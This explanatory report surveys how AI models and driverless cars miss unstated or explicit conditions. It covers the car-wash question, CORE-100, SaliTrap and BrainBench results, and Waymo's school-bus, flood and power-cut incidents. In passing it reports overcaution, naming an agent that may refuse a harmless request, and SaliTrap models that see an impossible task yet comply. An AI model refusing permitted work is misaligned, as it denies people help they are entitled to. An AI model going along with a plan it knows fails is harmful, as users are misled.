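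The agents also weren't given all of the benchmark's rules. Chen and colleagues report that incompletely disclosed rules or thresholds affected 574 of GPT-6 Astra's 645 failed attempts (89%). The missing information included limits on joint speed and on how hard parts of a puzzle could press against each other. An agent can't plan around a limit it hasn't been given, although GPT-6 Astra might have failed many of these attempts anyway. Chen and colleagues say that only tests with fully disclosed rules could show how much of the failure is due to the agents.

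### Adding an external plan checker

If someone can write down the rules, a program can check a plan before the agent acts on it. The language model proposes a plan, the checker reports the first broken precondition or unmet goal, and the model tries again. Researchers call this arrangement LLM-Modulo. The model may never find a plan that passes, but any plan that does pass is valid under the checker's rules.

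Early attempts to pair language models with a separate planner or checker helped weak models a great deal. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) found that a classical planner could quickly repair a language model's faulty draft plans. By 2024, according to Valmeekam and colleagues, a model paired with a checker reached 82% on a subset of the Blocksworld problems, while the best ordinary model alone solved 63% of the full set. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) found that a checker also improved the results of o1, which still made mistakes.

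Another method is to have the language model translate the request into formal rules and leave the search to a classical planner. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this and corrects the translation using error reports from a checking program. The table shows its effect on GPT-5.4.

| Task | GPT-5.4 alone | With translation and planner |
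|---|---|---|
| Depots | 21% | 90% |
| Logistics | 49% | 100% |
| Blocksworld with misleading names | 33% | 100% |
| Logistics with disguised names | 7% | 100% |
| Calendar scheduling | 83% | 85% |
| Meeting planning | 85% | 81% |
| Trip planning | 5% | 3% |

The system greatly improved results on the first four tasks but made no clear difference on the last three, which mainly require satisfying several constraints at once. It barely helped Gemini 3 Flash, which already solved at least 97% of each of the first four tasks without it. Gemini also scored 98% on trip planning, so GPT-5.4's 5% may be due more to its settings or to how another model judged the answers than to its ability to plan.

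Both methods need formal rules that match the real task. When Lu and colleagues tried an earlier translation system, LLM+P, on SIMMER's recipes, it failed on all 100 because its formal version missed constraints that weren't written in the recipes. A translation that seems to work can be more dangerous than one that fails outright. If the rules leave out contamination, a checker will approve the plan to cut salad on the unwashed board. A planner that searches for the shortest plan will choose it over the safe one, because washing the board adds a step that the rules don't require.

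## Reasoning about what a request leaves unsaid

A plan checker can enforce only the rules that somebody wrote down, and people leave many conditions out of a request because they take them for granted. In February 2026 a user of the social network Mastodon told four chat assistants that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, then asked whether to walk or drive. All four recommended walking. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash, a condition the user left unstated.

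The question spread widely, and within days the software company Opper put it to 53 models. Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* reports that 11 chose driving on a single attempt. In a second test of ten attempts each, only five chose driving every time, and 33 never did. Nearly all the wrong answers gave the same reason, that 50 metres is a short distance and walking saves fuel.

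Some right answers were given for bad reasons. Perplexity's model Sonar first recommended driving because walking burns calories and producing the food to replace them causes pollution. In the ten repeats it made the same argument but recommended walking each time.

### How distance competes with the unstated condition

Li and colleagues measured how strongly models prefer one answer to the other. A language model gives every possible next word a probability, and researchers can read these probabilities directly if the model's weights are public. Li and colleagues gave seven such models a version of the question with the car wash 100 metres away, and compared the probabilities of the two answers:

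s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

A positive score favours walking. At +2.2, for example, "walk" is about nine times as probable as "drive".

The researchers worded the car-wash question in six ways and did the same for two similar questions, about filling the tank at a petrol station and replacing a flat tyre at a tyre shop. Six of the seven models preferred walking for every wording of the car-wash question. Across all three questions, those six models together got 9 of 108 prompts right. The seventh, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, got 16 of 18 right. The car wash is a clearer test than the tyre shop, since some people would rather not drive on a flat tyre.

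Li and colleagues then varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. For comparison, they did the same with a trip to a coffee shop, which doesn't require a car. A model that based its choice on the need to bring the car would prefer to drive to the car wash at every distance. The table shows results for four of the models.

| Model | Score for coffee, 10 m away | Score for car wash, 10 m away | Shortest tested distance at which it drives for coffee | Same, for the car wash |
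|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +13.8 | +5.0 | 1 km | 200 m |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | 5 km | 2 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +6.1 | +2.4 | 3 km | 1 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | 500 m | 10 m |

In all seven models, the preference for walking weakened with distance in a similar way for both trips. The need to bring the car lowered the score by a roughly constant amount, so it influenced the decision but didn't determine it. GPT-OSS-120B answered correctly because it barely preferred walking even for coffee ten metres away. The car-wash question lowered its score by 2.5 on average, compared with 2.9 for Qwen3-32B, so its correct answers don't show that it gave more weight to the need for the car.

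These scores are for immediate answers, given without written reasoning. Wunderlich's test required each model to give a reason with its choice, and GPT-OSS-120B chose driving only once in ten attempts. A model's result on this question can evidently depend heavily on how the tester asks it.

Conspicuous cues mislead larger models too, including on questions that aren't about cars. Li and colleagues also tested 14 models, including several of the best from early 2026, on a broader set of everyday questions. For 19 of the scenarios, they wrote versions with a strong, medium and weak cue, such as a car wash that is 50 metres, a ten-minute walk or two miles away. Average accuracy rose from 70% with the strong cue to 84% with the weak one.

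### Removing the condition

Researchers have long tested machines' common sense by changing one detail in a question and seeing whether the machine's answer changes. In 2012 Hector Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern proposed Winograd schemas, which they hoped a machine could not solve just by matching words that often occur together. In one example, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because it is too big, and the machine must work out what "it" refers to. Changing "big" to "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase. By about 2019, language models trained on large amounts of text and then on similar examples were getting about 90% right, but they still made elementary mistakes on other problems.

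Li and colleagues applied the same idea to unstated conditions in a benchmark called CORE-100. It has 100 pairs of questions, each offering a choice between a shortcut and the action that the condition calls for. In the second version, a small edit removes the condition. For example, a couch that is too heavy to carry becomes a lamp. If p_A is how often a model chooses the more demanding action when the condition applies, and p_R is how often it does so when the condition doesn't, its selectivity is

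S = p_A − p_R

A model that always recommends driving scores zero, because it does so in both versions.

Li and colleagues tested ten models in July 2026, asking each version seven times. The last column covers the 16 scenarios that, like the car wash one, require some object to be present.

| | Condition applies (p_A) | Condition removed (p_R) | Selectivity | p_A when an object must be present |
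|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 | 96% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% | 0.83 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 | 47% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 | 28% |
| Human raters | 96.5% | 9.8% | 0.87 | – |

All ten models applied a condition that was absent more often than they missed one that was real. A test with only the first version of each question, where the condition is real, would overrate them all. Claude Opus 4.6 would also rank first on that test, although it ranks fourth on selectivity.

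When models missed a condition, it was usually that an object had to be present. On average, they chose the right action in 73% of cases with this kind of condition, compared with at least 92% for every other kind. Asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres fitted, models chose to drive only 46% of the time on average.

Stating the condition explicitly helped the weaker models. It raised Llama 4 Scout's accuracy from 80% to 97%, while an irrelevant clause of similar length made no difference. Llama could evidently use the condition when it was stated, so its difficulty was in inferring the condition when it wasn't.

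### Impossible tasks with distracting numbers

A model may also notice that a request can't work and help with it anyway. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, study what they call salience bias, in which conspicuous details such as numbers lead a model to calculate instead of considering whether the task is possible. Their benchmark, SaliTrap, has 1,145 tasks that are impossible as described, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, using a lighter at a depth of 50 metres, and buying umbrellas today to prevent yesterday's rain. Each task also contains figures that invite a calculation. To pass, a model has to identify the problem and refuse to produce a plan that ignores it.

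The table gives results for six of the 12 models.

| Model | Passed | Did the task without objecting | Saw the problem but complied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.8% | 31.1% | 13.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.5% | 32.4% | 21.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27.7% | 49.4% | 22.9% |
| GLM-5.1 | 27.1% | 28.6% | 44.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.4% | 51.8% | 33.2% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 8.8% | 59.0% | 23.8% |

The table's three columns add up to more than 99% for every model except MiniMax-M2.7. The paper also describes responses that raised the problem only after starting the calculation, and its other figures imply that these were about 12% of Claude Opus 4.7's responses. One of the columns must therefore include them, so the division between the outcomes is somewhat uncertain.

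Wu and colleagues had software rewrite each task until it read naturally and a strong model failed it, and they kept the versions that met both conditions. The pass rates therefore don't show how often models fail in everyday use. Within the benchmark, tasks with more distracting numbers had lower pass rates.

DeepSeek V4 Pro passed only 14.4% of the SaliTrap tasks, although it had the highest selectivity on CORE-100. CORE-100 shows the model two options, one of which is the right action, while SaliTrap requires it to object to a request that looks like an ordinary planning problem. A model can apparently be good at the first and poor at the second, so a single score for "common sense" would be misleading.

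Wu and colleagues argue that models have the relevant knowledge but that the framing of the task suppresses it. They took cases in which four models had pointed out the problem but complied anyway, and asked the models about the underlying fact without the task. More than 90% of the answers were right. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model that had pointed out the problem clearly had the knowledge. The result doesn't show whether models also had the knowledge when they did the task without objecting, which was the more common failure for most of the 12 models.

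Telling two of the models to check first whether the task was possible raised their pass rates substantially. But every task in SaliTrap is impossible, so the test can't show whether the same instruction would also make a model object to possible tasks.

### BrainBench and SimpleBench

The car-wash question is one of many kinds of trap. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) contains 100 short questions in 20 categories, each built around a different tempting mistake. One question is whether to google the troubleshooting steps or phone the provider when the internet connection is down. Another is whether to walk or sail to a repair dock 100 metres along the shore when the boat itself needs repair.

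Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking scored highest of the eight models tested, at 80.3%. GPT-5.4 scored 74.0% with extended thinking and 70.7% without it, and the much older GPT-4o scored 39.7%. Questions about objects that had to be present were among the hardest, averaging 40%. Models also varied from one attempt to the next. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered correctly 74.3% of the time but was right on every attempt for only 58% of the questions.

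Results for single categories are fragile because each category has few answers. Tang describes ten runs per question, but the totals of 300 answers per model imply three runs, which leaves 15 answers per category. With extended thinking, Claude Opus 4.6 appeared to be 6.7 percentage points less accurate on questions about objects that had to be present, a difference of one answer.

Tang designed the questions to be trivially easy for people but did not test them on a group of people. All eight models got the same three questions wrong every time. These questions may expose a weakness the models share, or their expected answers may be debatable, and human answers would help to tell which.

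SimpleBench, an older test of everyday reasoning about space, time and social situations, does have a human score, which is 83.7%. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 41.7% in 2024, and by November 2025 the best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, had reached 76.4%. The remaining gap of about seven points is hard to interpret because the human score comes from only nine people.

### A template that works alone

Making a model write down its goal before it answers can help a lot. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, put the car-wash question to Claude Sonnet 4.5 with different prompts, 20 times each. Without any instructions, the model never gave the correct answer, which is to drive. With a template called STAR, which made it describe the situation, task, action and result in that order, it recommended driving in 17 runs. When it was instead given facts about the user, including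 that the car was in the driveway, it recommended driving in only 6.

The model's description of the task seems to have determined whether it succeeded. The description was mainly about the car, for example getting it to the car wash, in all 17 successful runs with the template, and about the person in the three failures. Everything a language model writes becomes part of the text it continues from, so a goal that mentions the car makes "drive" a more likely conclusion.

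In a follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Jo tried the template on the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. With the template by itself, the model answered correctly in all 100 runs. Jo then put the same template inside the instructions of a real product, an interview coach whose prompt had grown to more than 60 lines. The model answered correctly in none of 20 runs with one user's profile and in 6 of 20 with another's.

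Jo argues that other instructions in the long prompt, such as to lead with specifics, made the model answer before it reasoned. In one separate trial, the model first recommended walking and then worked out that the car had to be driven there. But Jo's scoring found no mention of the condition in the 20 runs that all failed, so the model can't usually have answered early and then reasoned correctly. The long prompt also asked for most answers in 30 to 60 words, which may have left no room for the four steps. Jo didn't test these instructions separately. Jo also didn't ask Sonnet 4.6 the question without the template, so it is unclear how much the template contributed to the perfect score.

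Neither experiment included a version in which walking was right, such as going to the car wash to buy a gift card. Li and colleagues tested three similar instructions on four models, using both versions of each CORE-100 question. Only one of the 12 pairings of instruction and model reliably improved selectivity, by about four percentage points. When GPT-5.4 was told to list the necessary conditions first, its accuracy hardly changed on questions where a condition was present, but the model applied absent conditions about five percentage points more often.

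### Real gains and training on a famous question

Once a question is famous, it may end up in a model's training data, either because developers add it or because it is all over the web. The model could then learn that "drive" is the answer to the car-wash question and still recommend walking to the tyre shop.

The five models that passed all ten of Wunderlich's trials can hardly have learned the answer in this way, since Opper published the results four days after the original post. One of them, Claude Opus 4.6, later also chose correctly in every CORE-100 scenario where an object had to be present, which is good evidence of a general ability to notice this kind of condition. Another, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, is a small and much older model, yet it beat the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was right only four times in ten. A single question is therefore a poor way to rank models, even when none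 of them has seen it before.

The problem also persisted after the question became famous. *The Carwash Test, Part II* used a similar question, with the car wash 100 feet away, and found that the wrong answer was still more common than the right one in March 2026.

The rise on SimpleBench also came before the car-wash question existed. GPT-5.4 scored 31 percentage points higher than GPT-4o across the many kinds of trap in BrainBench, though some of these may resemble puzzles in the training data. Models average 95% on questions about exponential growth, and Tang suggests this is because the questions resemble well-known riddles in the training data.

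It is less clear that newer models are better at ignoring a condition that doesn't apply. DeepSeek R1, released in early 2025, had the second-highest selectivity on CORE-100, at 0.84. GPT-5.4, released more than a year later, scored 0.61. None of these studies tested GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, so the scores may understate what the best current models can do.

### How people answer

Some people fail the car-wash test too, which is a common objection to it. At Opper's request, the company Rapidata put the same choice to 10,000 people, and 71.5% correctly chose driving. Only seven of the 53 models beat that rate over ten attempts.

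The people in the poll chose between two buttons and had little reason to think carefully. But if careless clicking explained all the errors, 57% of respondents would have had to choose at random, so some people probably did misjudge the question.

CORE-100's trained, paid raters chose the right action 96.5% of the time when a condition applied. That figure is probably too high for people in general, because the benchmark included only scenarios on which at least four of five raters agreed. SimpleBench's 83.7% lies between the two figures. None of these results shows how often a representative group of attentive adults would get the original question right.

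Another objection is that the question is odd. People rarely ask questions with obvious answers, so a helpful listener might look for a reading that makes the question worth asking, perhaps that the car is already at the car wash. This objection relies on the philosopher Paul Grice's principles of conversation, which *The Car Wash Test* uses to defend the expected answer. If the speaker mentions nothing unusual, the listener should assume that the car is at hand, that it runs and that the speaker wants to wash it at the car wash.

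The models' explanations give little evidence that they had found a cleverer reading. In about 70% of the failures in Jo's first study, the model considered only distance, and in about 20% it added justifications such as saving fuel. In the remaining 10%, it acknowledged that the car had to be at the car wash but still recommended walking. CORE-100's raters also gave the unedited questions an average of about 4 out of 5 for naturalness. The objection may explain some of the human errors better than it explains the models' errors.

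### From a text question to an acting system

An agent that acts on a wrong answer may discover its mistake. A robot that walked to the car wash would arrive without a car and could go back for it, losing a few minutes. A wrong answer to a written question is more worrying when an agent acting on it would see no sign of the mistake or couldn't undo what it had done.

A model can identify unstated conditions in a text test and still produce a flawed plan. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a condition in CORE-100, but 29% of its plans in Lu and colleagues' simulated kitchen contained a hidden failure. GPT-5.4 missed 8% of the conditions, and 56% of its plans contained a hidden failure. Two models are too few to show that the text test predicts the kitchen results. The two options in CORE-100 also point the model to the decision it has to make, whereas a recipe doesn't mark the step where an unstated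 condition matters. A long recipe also has many steps at which the model can overlook one.

Text questions give even less information about robots that learned their movements from demonstrations. The LIBERO-Pro2.0 policies that grasped at a missing object were probably repeating a memorised movement, although the failure looked like the car-wash error. If so, better answers to questions about cars would not fix it.

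The opposite error, applying conditions too freely, also causes problems in use. An agent may wash a cup that only has to catch a drip, or refuse a harmless request. Testers could look for both errors by running each physical task with and without the condition, as CORE-100 does in text.

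## Driverless cars and stopped school buses

In autumn 2025, driverless taxis owned by Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, repeatedly stopped or slowed for school buses in Austin and Atlanta and then drove past them. A driver who is blocking a city bus should usually move out of its way, but a driver facing a school bus that is letting children on or off must stay still, even if that holds up the bus. Waymo had to give a federal regulator a written account of the cause.

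When a US school bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign on a hinged stop arm. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, notes in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) that section 545.066 of the Texas Transportation Code makes it an offence to fail to stop, or to remain stopped, when approaching such a bus. A car that stops but drives on too early therefore also breaks the law. Passing a bus with its signals on is a major violation in all 50 states, according to Wilkins (2025) in *Waymo's Software Patch to Not Run Down Children Getting Off School Buses*.

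### From the Atlanta video to the recall

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car with no safety driver approached a stopped school bus in Atlanta from a side street on the bus's right. According to *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the car stopped at first. It then steered right to avoid the front corner of the bus, turned left across its front, and drove along its entire left side. It passed close to students who were getting off, then passed the extended stop arm.

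A local television station broadcast video of the incident, and NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, so the agency thought there had very likely been similar incidents.

On 24 November 2025, the director of NHTSA's defects office asked Waymo about 19 incidents that the Austin school district had documented, in which the company's driverless cars passed stopped school buses (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). In one of them, the car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025).

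The district asked Waymo to stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). This would have cut about eight hours a day from the cars' operational design domain, the places, times and conditions in which an automated driving system is designed to work. Waymo disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk and declined.

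By then Waymo had already changed the software. In October its engineers had investigated why its cars were passing buses with the stop arm out more often, and found a cause. On 30 October a company safety committee decided to send a correction without waiting for the next regular release. The correction reached all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November, eight weeks after the first event that Waymo linked to the fault. On 10 December Waymo filed recall 25E084, which covered 3,067 vehicles. No car had to go to a workshop, because Waymo owned them all and had already updated them.

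### How an update set two rules against each other

Waymo explained the cause in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software has features that keep a car from getting in the way of priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses. On 20 August 2025 Waymo released an update that changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car that was yielding to a school bus as impeding the bus or another priority vehicle. The car then drove on to get out of the way.

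This can happen without anyone changing either rule. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a car makes way whenever it estimates a chance of more than 50% that it is blocking a bus. At a typical school stop, the old software estimates 20%, so the car stays where it is. The new software estimates 60% for the same scene, so the car moves. The rules already had this weakness, but the old predictions rarely exposed it.

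Engineers call this a regression, meaning that an update broke something that used to work. Of the changes that Wibowo and colleagues list, the closest is a change in the implementation of the policy. There was no distribution shift in the car's surroundings, because the buses, the streets and the law had not changed. Running the August release on recordings of earlier school stops might have revealed the regression.

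After the correction, the rule to stay stopped for a school bus with its signals on took priority over the rule to make way. This is a more reliable fix than better predictions alone, because the car should stay stopped even if its software wrongly determines that it is in the way. The law also requires the car to stay stopped if it really is in the way.

Waymo described the cars as "stopped or stopping" for the buses, which implies that the cars had detected them. The explanation is the company's own, but the timing supports it. The August release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, the first known event was on 22 September, and the first related citation was on 25 September. But schools had also recently reopened after the summer, so some rise in incidents was likely even without a fault.

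The fault may not account for every incident. Waymo linked it to 12 citations, the last on 14 November, while the Austin district alone had documented 19 incidents by 24 November. The other seven may have had a different cause or may not have led to citations.

It is also unclear whether the fault explains the Atlanta incident. GearCrushers' *Waymo recalls 3000 robotaxis after failing to stop for school buses* reports that Waymo first told the magazine *Car and Driver* that the bus was partly blocking a driveway the car was leaving, and that the lights and stop sign were not visible to the car's sensors. That could explain why the car set off, because it was on the opposite side of the bus from the stop arm, but not so well why it then drove past the arm. The first event in the recall filing has the same date but may be a different event, since Waymo names no city and describes a car that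 slowed to 5 mph, whereas the car in Atlanta stopped.

### The wrong answer on 12 January

The Austin school district told NHTSA of five incidents in November, after Waymo had said that it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). But the last cars received the update on 17 November, so some of the cars involved may still have had the old version.

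Later incidents leave no such doubt. In January 2026, when the NTSB opened its own investigation, Waymo's cars had at least two dozen violations in Austin, at least four of them since the update, as CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reports. The NTSB has published a detailed preliminary account of one, which happened on a clear, dry morning on 12 January:

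1. At about 7:55, a school bus heading west on East Oltorf Street stopped in the right-hand lane to pick up students. It flashed its red lights and extended two stop arms. The road has two through-lanes in each direction and no divider.
2. An empty Waymo car, heading east in the inner lane, was the first vehicle to stop.
3. Three passenger vehicles travelling in the same direction as the bus overtook it in the next lane.
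4. The Waymo car contacted remote assistance, a service in which a distant human gives a driverless vehicle information or advice. It sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"
5. Another vehicle passed the bus, in the lane to the right of the Waymo car.
6. A remote assistance worker in Novi, Michigan, replied "No".
7. The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and so did the vehicle behind it.

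Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and none hit anyone. Two days later, the district recorded another incident involving a bus on a route for students with special needs.

The preliminary report doesn't explain why the worker answered "No". The picture may have been poor or late, or the worker may have misread it. The question also combined two conditions, so "No" could have meant that the vehicle wasn't a school bus or that its signals were off. Nearly six weeks earlier, NHTSA had asked Waymo in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) how the car or a remote assistant decides whether to proceed past a stopped school bus.

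### The recall query

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006, which covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles, and closed its earlier investigation. The agency will assess whether Waymo's correction was adequate and what caused the incidents that followed. Most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the correction, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

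Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out that a recall query is not a finding that the remedy failed. NHTSA's summary lists eight citations from the Austin district but treats the total number of incidents as confidential. NHTSA says most of the incidents it counted came after the correction, but without the total, that is little evidence of whether the cars passed buses more or less often afterward, because the two periods differ in length. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks, and the following year had about 35 weeks of school. If there had been 20 incidents in the first nine weeks and 30 in the next 35, most would have come after the correction, yet the weekly rate would have fallen from 2.2 to 0.9.

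Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. It also said it would answer the agency's questions and supported further discussion of how recalls should work for software that companies can keep updating, according to EcoloAuto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*.

Eight months without a citation would be an improvement on the previous autumn, though the period includes the summer holidays. A citation requires somebody to record the violation and act on it. The first event linked to the fault, which Waymo's own monitoring found, never led to a citation. The number of incidents since March would be better evidence than the lack of citations.

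### Where each failure occurred

The table applies the four questions about a failure to the three versions of this one.

| | Perceived | Interpreted | Chose | Handed over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta, 22 September | The bus, but not its signals, by Waymo's first account | Unknown | Drove around the bus | No request for help described |
| The fault in the recall | The bus | Concluded that it was in the way | Made way instead of staying still | No request for help described |
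| Austin, 12 January | A vehicle that might be a school bus with active signals | Unsure, then accepted a wrong answer | Drove on | Asked for help and received a wrong answer |

In the fault that led to the recall, the car misjudged what the bus needed and gave that judgment priority over the requirement to remain stopped. Waymo's fix mainly addresses the second error.

The corrected rule still applies only if the car registers that the signals are on. On 12 January, the car referred that question to a person. If the car then treated the bus as having no active signals, the corrected rule would not have kept it stopped, however well written. An incident like this after the update shows that the update was not enough to stop cars from passing school buses, but not that the original fault has come back.

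A remedy for the January incident would have to address the question the car asks the worker, the worker's answer, or how much weight the car gives that answer. If the wording confused the worker, splitting the question in two would help. If the picture was bad, the car could wait for a second opinion whenever it had some evidence of flashing lights. Waiting usually delays the car by a minute or so, whereas passing the bus could injure a child.

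### Whether the cars lacked common sense

Under the definition used for the car-wash question, common sense means acting on conditions that nobody stated. Driving around a school bus as children get off is a different kind of failure, because the requirement to stop was explicit. It is in the law, the bus signals it with flashing lights, and Waymo had programmed its cars to follow it. To a bystander it still looks like a lack of common sense, since any adult knows that a school bus with its stop arm out isn't waiting for other vehicles to clear the road.

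The complaint about common sense still has some merit. Li and colleagues' test for common sense compares a case in which a condition applies with one in which it doesn't. A driver should make way for a city bus that is about to pull out but not for a school bus with its signals on, and the faulty software sometimes made way in both cases. Software that represented why drivers stop for school buses might have ruled out moving. The recall filing doesn't show how much the software represents about children or the purpose of the stop.

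"Lack of common sense" is too vague to be a useful diagnosis, though. It suggests that the car needed broader knowledge or better reasoning, but Waymo's account points to the way the software ordered its priorities and to an update that exposed the problem. The phrase fits the January incident even less well. The car stopped when the vehicles around it did not, and it sent a sensible query to a person, who gave the wrong answer. Five other vehicles, presumably all with human drivers, also passed the bus.

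### Comparison with human drivers

Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said in December 2025 that the November update had raised the cars' performance around school buses to "a level better than human drivers". In January, he said he was confident that their safety performance there was superior. He also said that human drivers in Austin had committed more than 10,000 violations a year around school buses before the district reduced the number.

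Waymo's total was far smaller, but so was its share of the traffic. A fair comparison would use violations per encounter with a stopped bus. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo how many such encounters each of its vehicles had had. Waymo has said that its cars safely navigate thousands of these encounters a week across the country, but this is too vague to give a rate for Austin.

Waymo's cars committed an average of 1.5 violations per school week in Austin up to 20 November, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Waymo issuing recall over safety concerns involving school buses* (2025). Over a 36-week school year, that would come to 54, or about 0.5% of the 10,000 committed by human drivers. By this rough calculation, Waymo's cars were better than human drivers only if they accounted for more than about 0.5% of all encounters with stopped buses in the city.

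The four violations known by late January occurred over about seven weeks of school. That rate would mean roughly 20 a year and lower the threshold to about 0.2%, which suggests that the update helped. But the threshold could be higher, because the count was "at least four" and the human total had fallen from 10,000 by an amount that Waymo's statement doesn't give. Waymo's claim could well be true, but these figures can't confirm it.

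Waymo may also mean that its cars are less likely to hit a child when they do pass a bus. Waymo points out in the recall filing that no collisions occurred and that the sensors for detecting pedestrians kept working. This is reasonable up to a point, because a computer doesn't get distracted, but a child hidden by the bus may be as invisible to the sensors as to a driver.

The absence of collisions is weak evidence that the passes were safe, since even a fairly dangerous manoeuvre would often end without one. If each pass had carried a 10% risk of hitting somebody, there would still have been about an 8% chance of no collisions in 24 passes. Waymo's low overall rate of injury crashes doesn't settle the question either, because passing a school bus without crashing doesn't raise that rate.

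## Driverless cars in floods, power cuts and collisions

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road in San Antonio, Texas. It detected the water and slowed down, but still drove in. The flood washed the car into Salado Creek but injured nobody, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026). Traffic Technology Today reports that another Waymo car had to be pulled out of high water on 4 April.

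### Driving into water the car had detected

Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles, every car it had equipped for driverless operation. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo said that on faster roads a car may slow but not stop when it detects a lane that may be too flooded to cross. The car in San Antonio therefore detected the water and identified it as possibly too deep, but wrongly continued driving. Waymo does not describe the car requesting help.

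Waymo left the cause field blank in its recall report, so it isn't clear why the car kept going. The Next Web's *Waymo's robotaxis keep driving into floods* attributes the failure to the lack of any rule that made the car stop for water. That could be right, but the report doesn't confirm it.

The software may instead have compared the risk of driving on with the risk of stopping, which would explain why the fault concerned faster roads. Suppose driving into deep water does 1,000 units of harm on average, while stopping does 10 on a quiet street and 100 on a fast road, where another car might hit the stopped car from behind. A car that minimises expected harm should stop on the quiet street if the chance of deep water is above 1%, but on the fast road only if it is above 10%. If it estimates the chance at 5%, it stops on the quiet street but drives on along the fast road. The fault would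 then lie in the 5% estimate, because water hides the road and makes depth hard to judge.

### Keeping the cars away from floods

On the day of the accident, Waymo narrowed its cars' operational design domain, using weather controls and map changes to keep them off faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. This works only if Waymo can predict a flood before a car reaches it, because it doesn't change how the car responds to water.

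Waymo had already paused service in San Francisco in December 2025 after a flash flood warning, according to KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather*. But official warnings can come too late. The Next Web reports that Waymo's weather monitoring relies partly on National Weather Service alerts, and that on 20 May 2026 an empty Waymo car got stuck on a flooded street in Midtown Atlanta before the agency had issued any flood alert. Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) describes footage from Atlanta of a car in water almost up to its headlights.

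The Next Web took the Atlanta incident as proof that the interim remedy had failed, but that holds only if the car was on one of the faster roads the remedy covered. If it wasn't, the car could have got stuck even though the new restrictions worked as intended, which would mean Waymo had defined the problem too narrowly. Waymo soon suspended service in Atlanta, Nashville and four Texas cities, according to the Miami Herald's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents*.

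The problem returned on 18 November, when a storm flooded streets in San Francisco. Waymo announced a suspension at about 11 a.m., after water had already trapped some cars. The mayor counted at least five immobilised Waymos, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). One passenger said her car had stopped at a flooded intersection and Waymo's staff tried for half an hour before they managed to move it remotely to the right-hand lane.

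*Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) reports that a Waymo car stopped in front of water spouting from manholes, blocking one of the few lanes that other vehicles could still use. Stopping would have saved the car in San Antonio, but the car on Oak Street also had to work out which route was still open and get out of the way.

Waymo paused its Bay Area service for the next storm at 4 a.m. on 23 November, after several days of discussion with the mayor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). Pausing early is a sensible way to avoid floods, but it leaves people without a ride whenever the forecast is wrong. In its reply to the recall report, NHTSA (2026) said the permanent remedy was still being developed. Six months later, Waymo was still relying on pauses, and it is unclear whether the remedy is finished.

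### Why so many cars stopped in the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes a car first asks a remote assistance worker to confirm its choice. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution in its early days and that they had worked in smaller power cuts.

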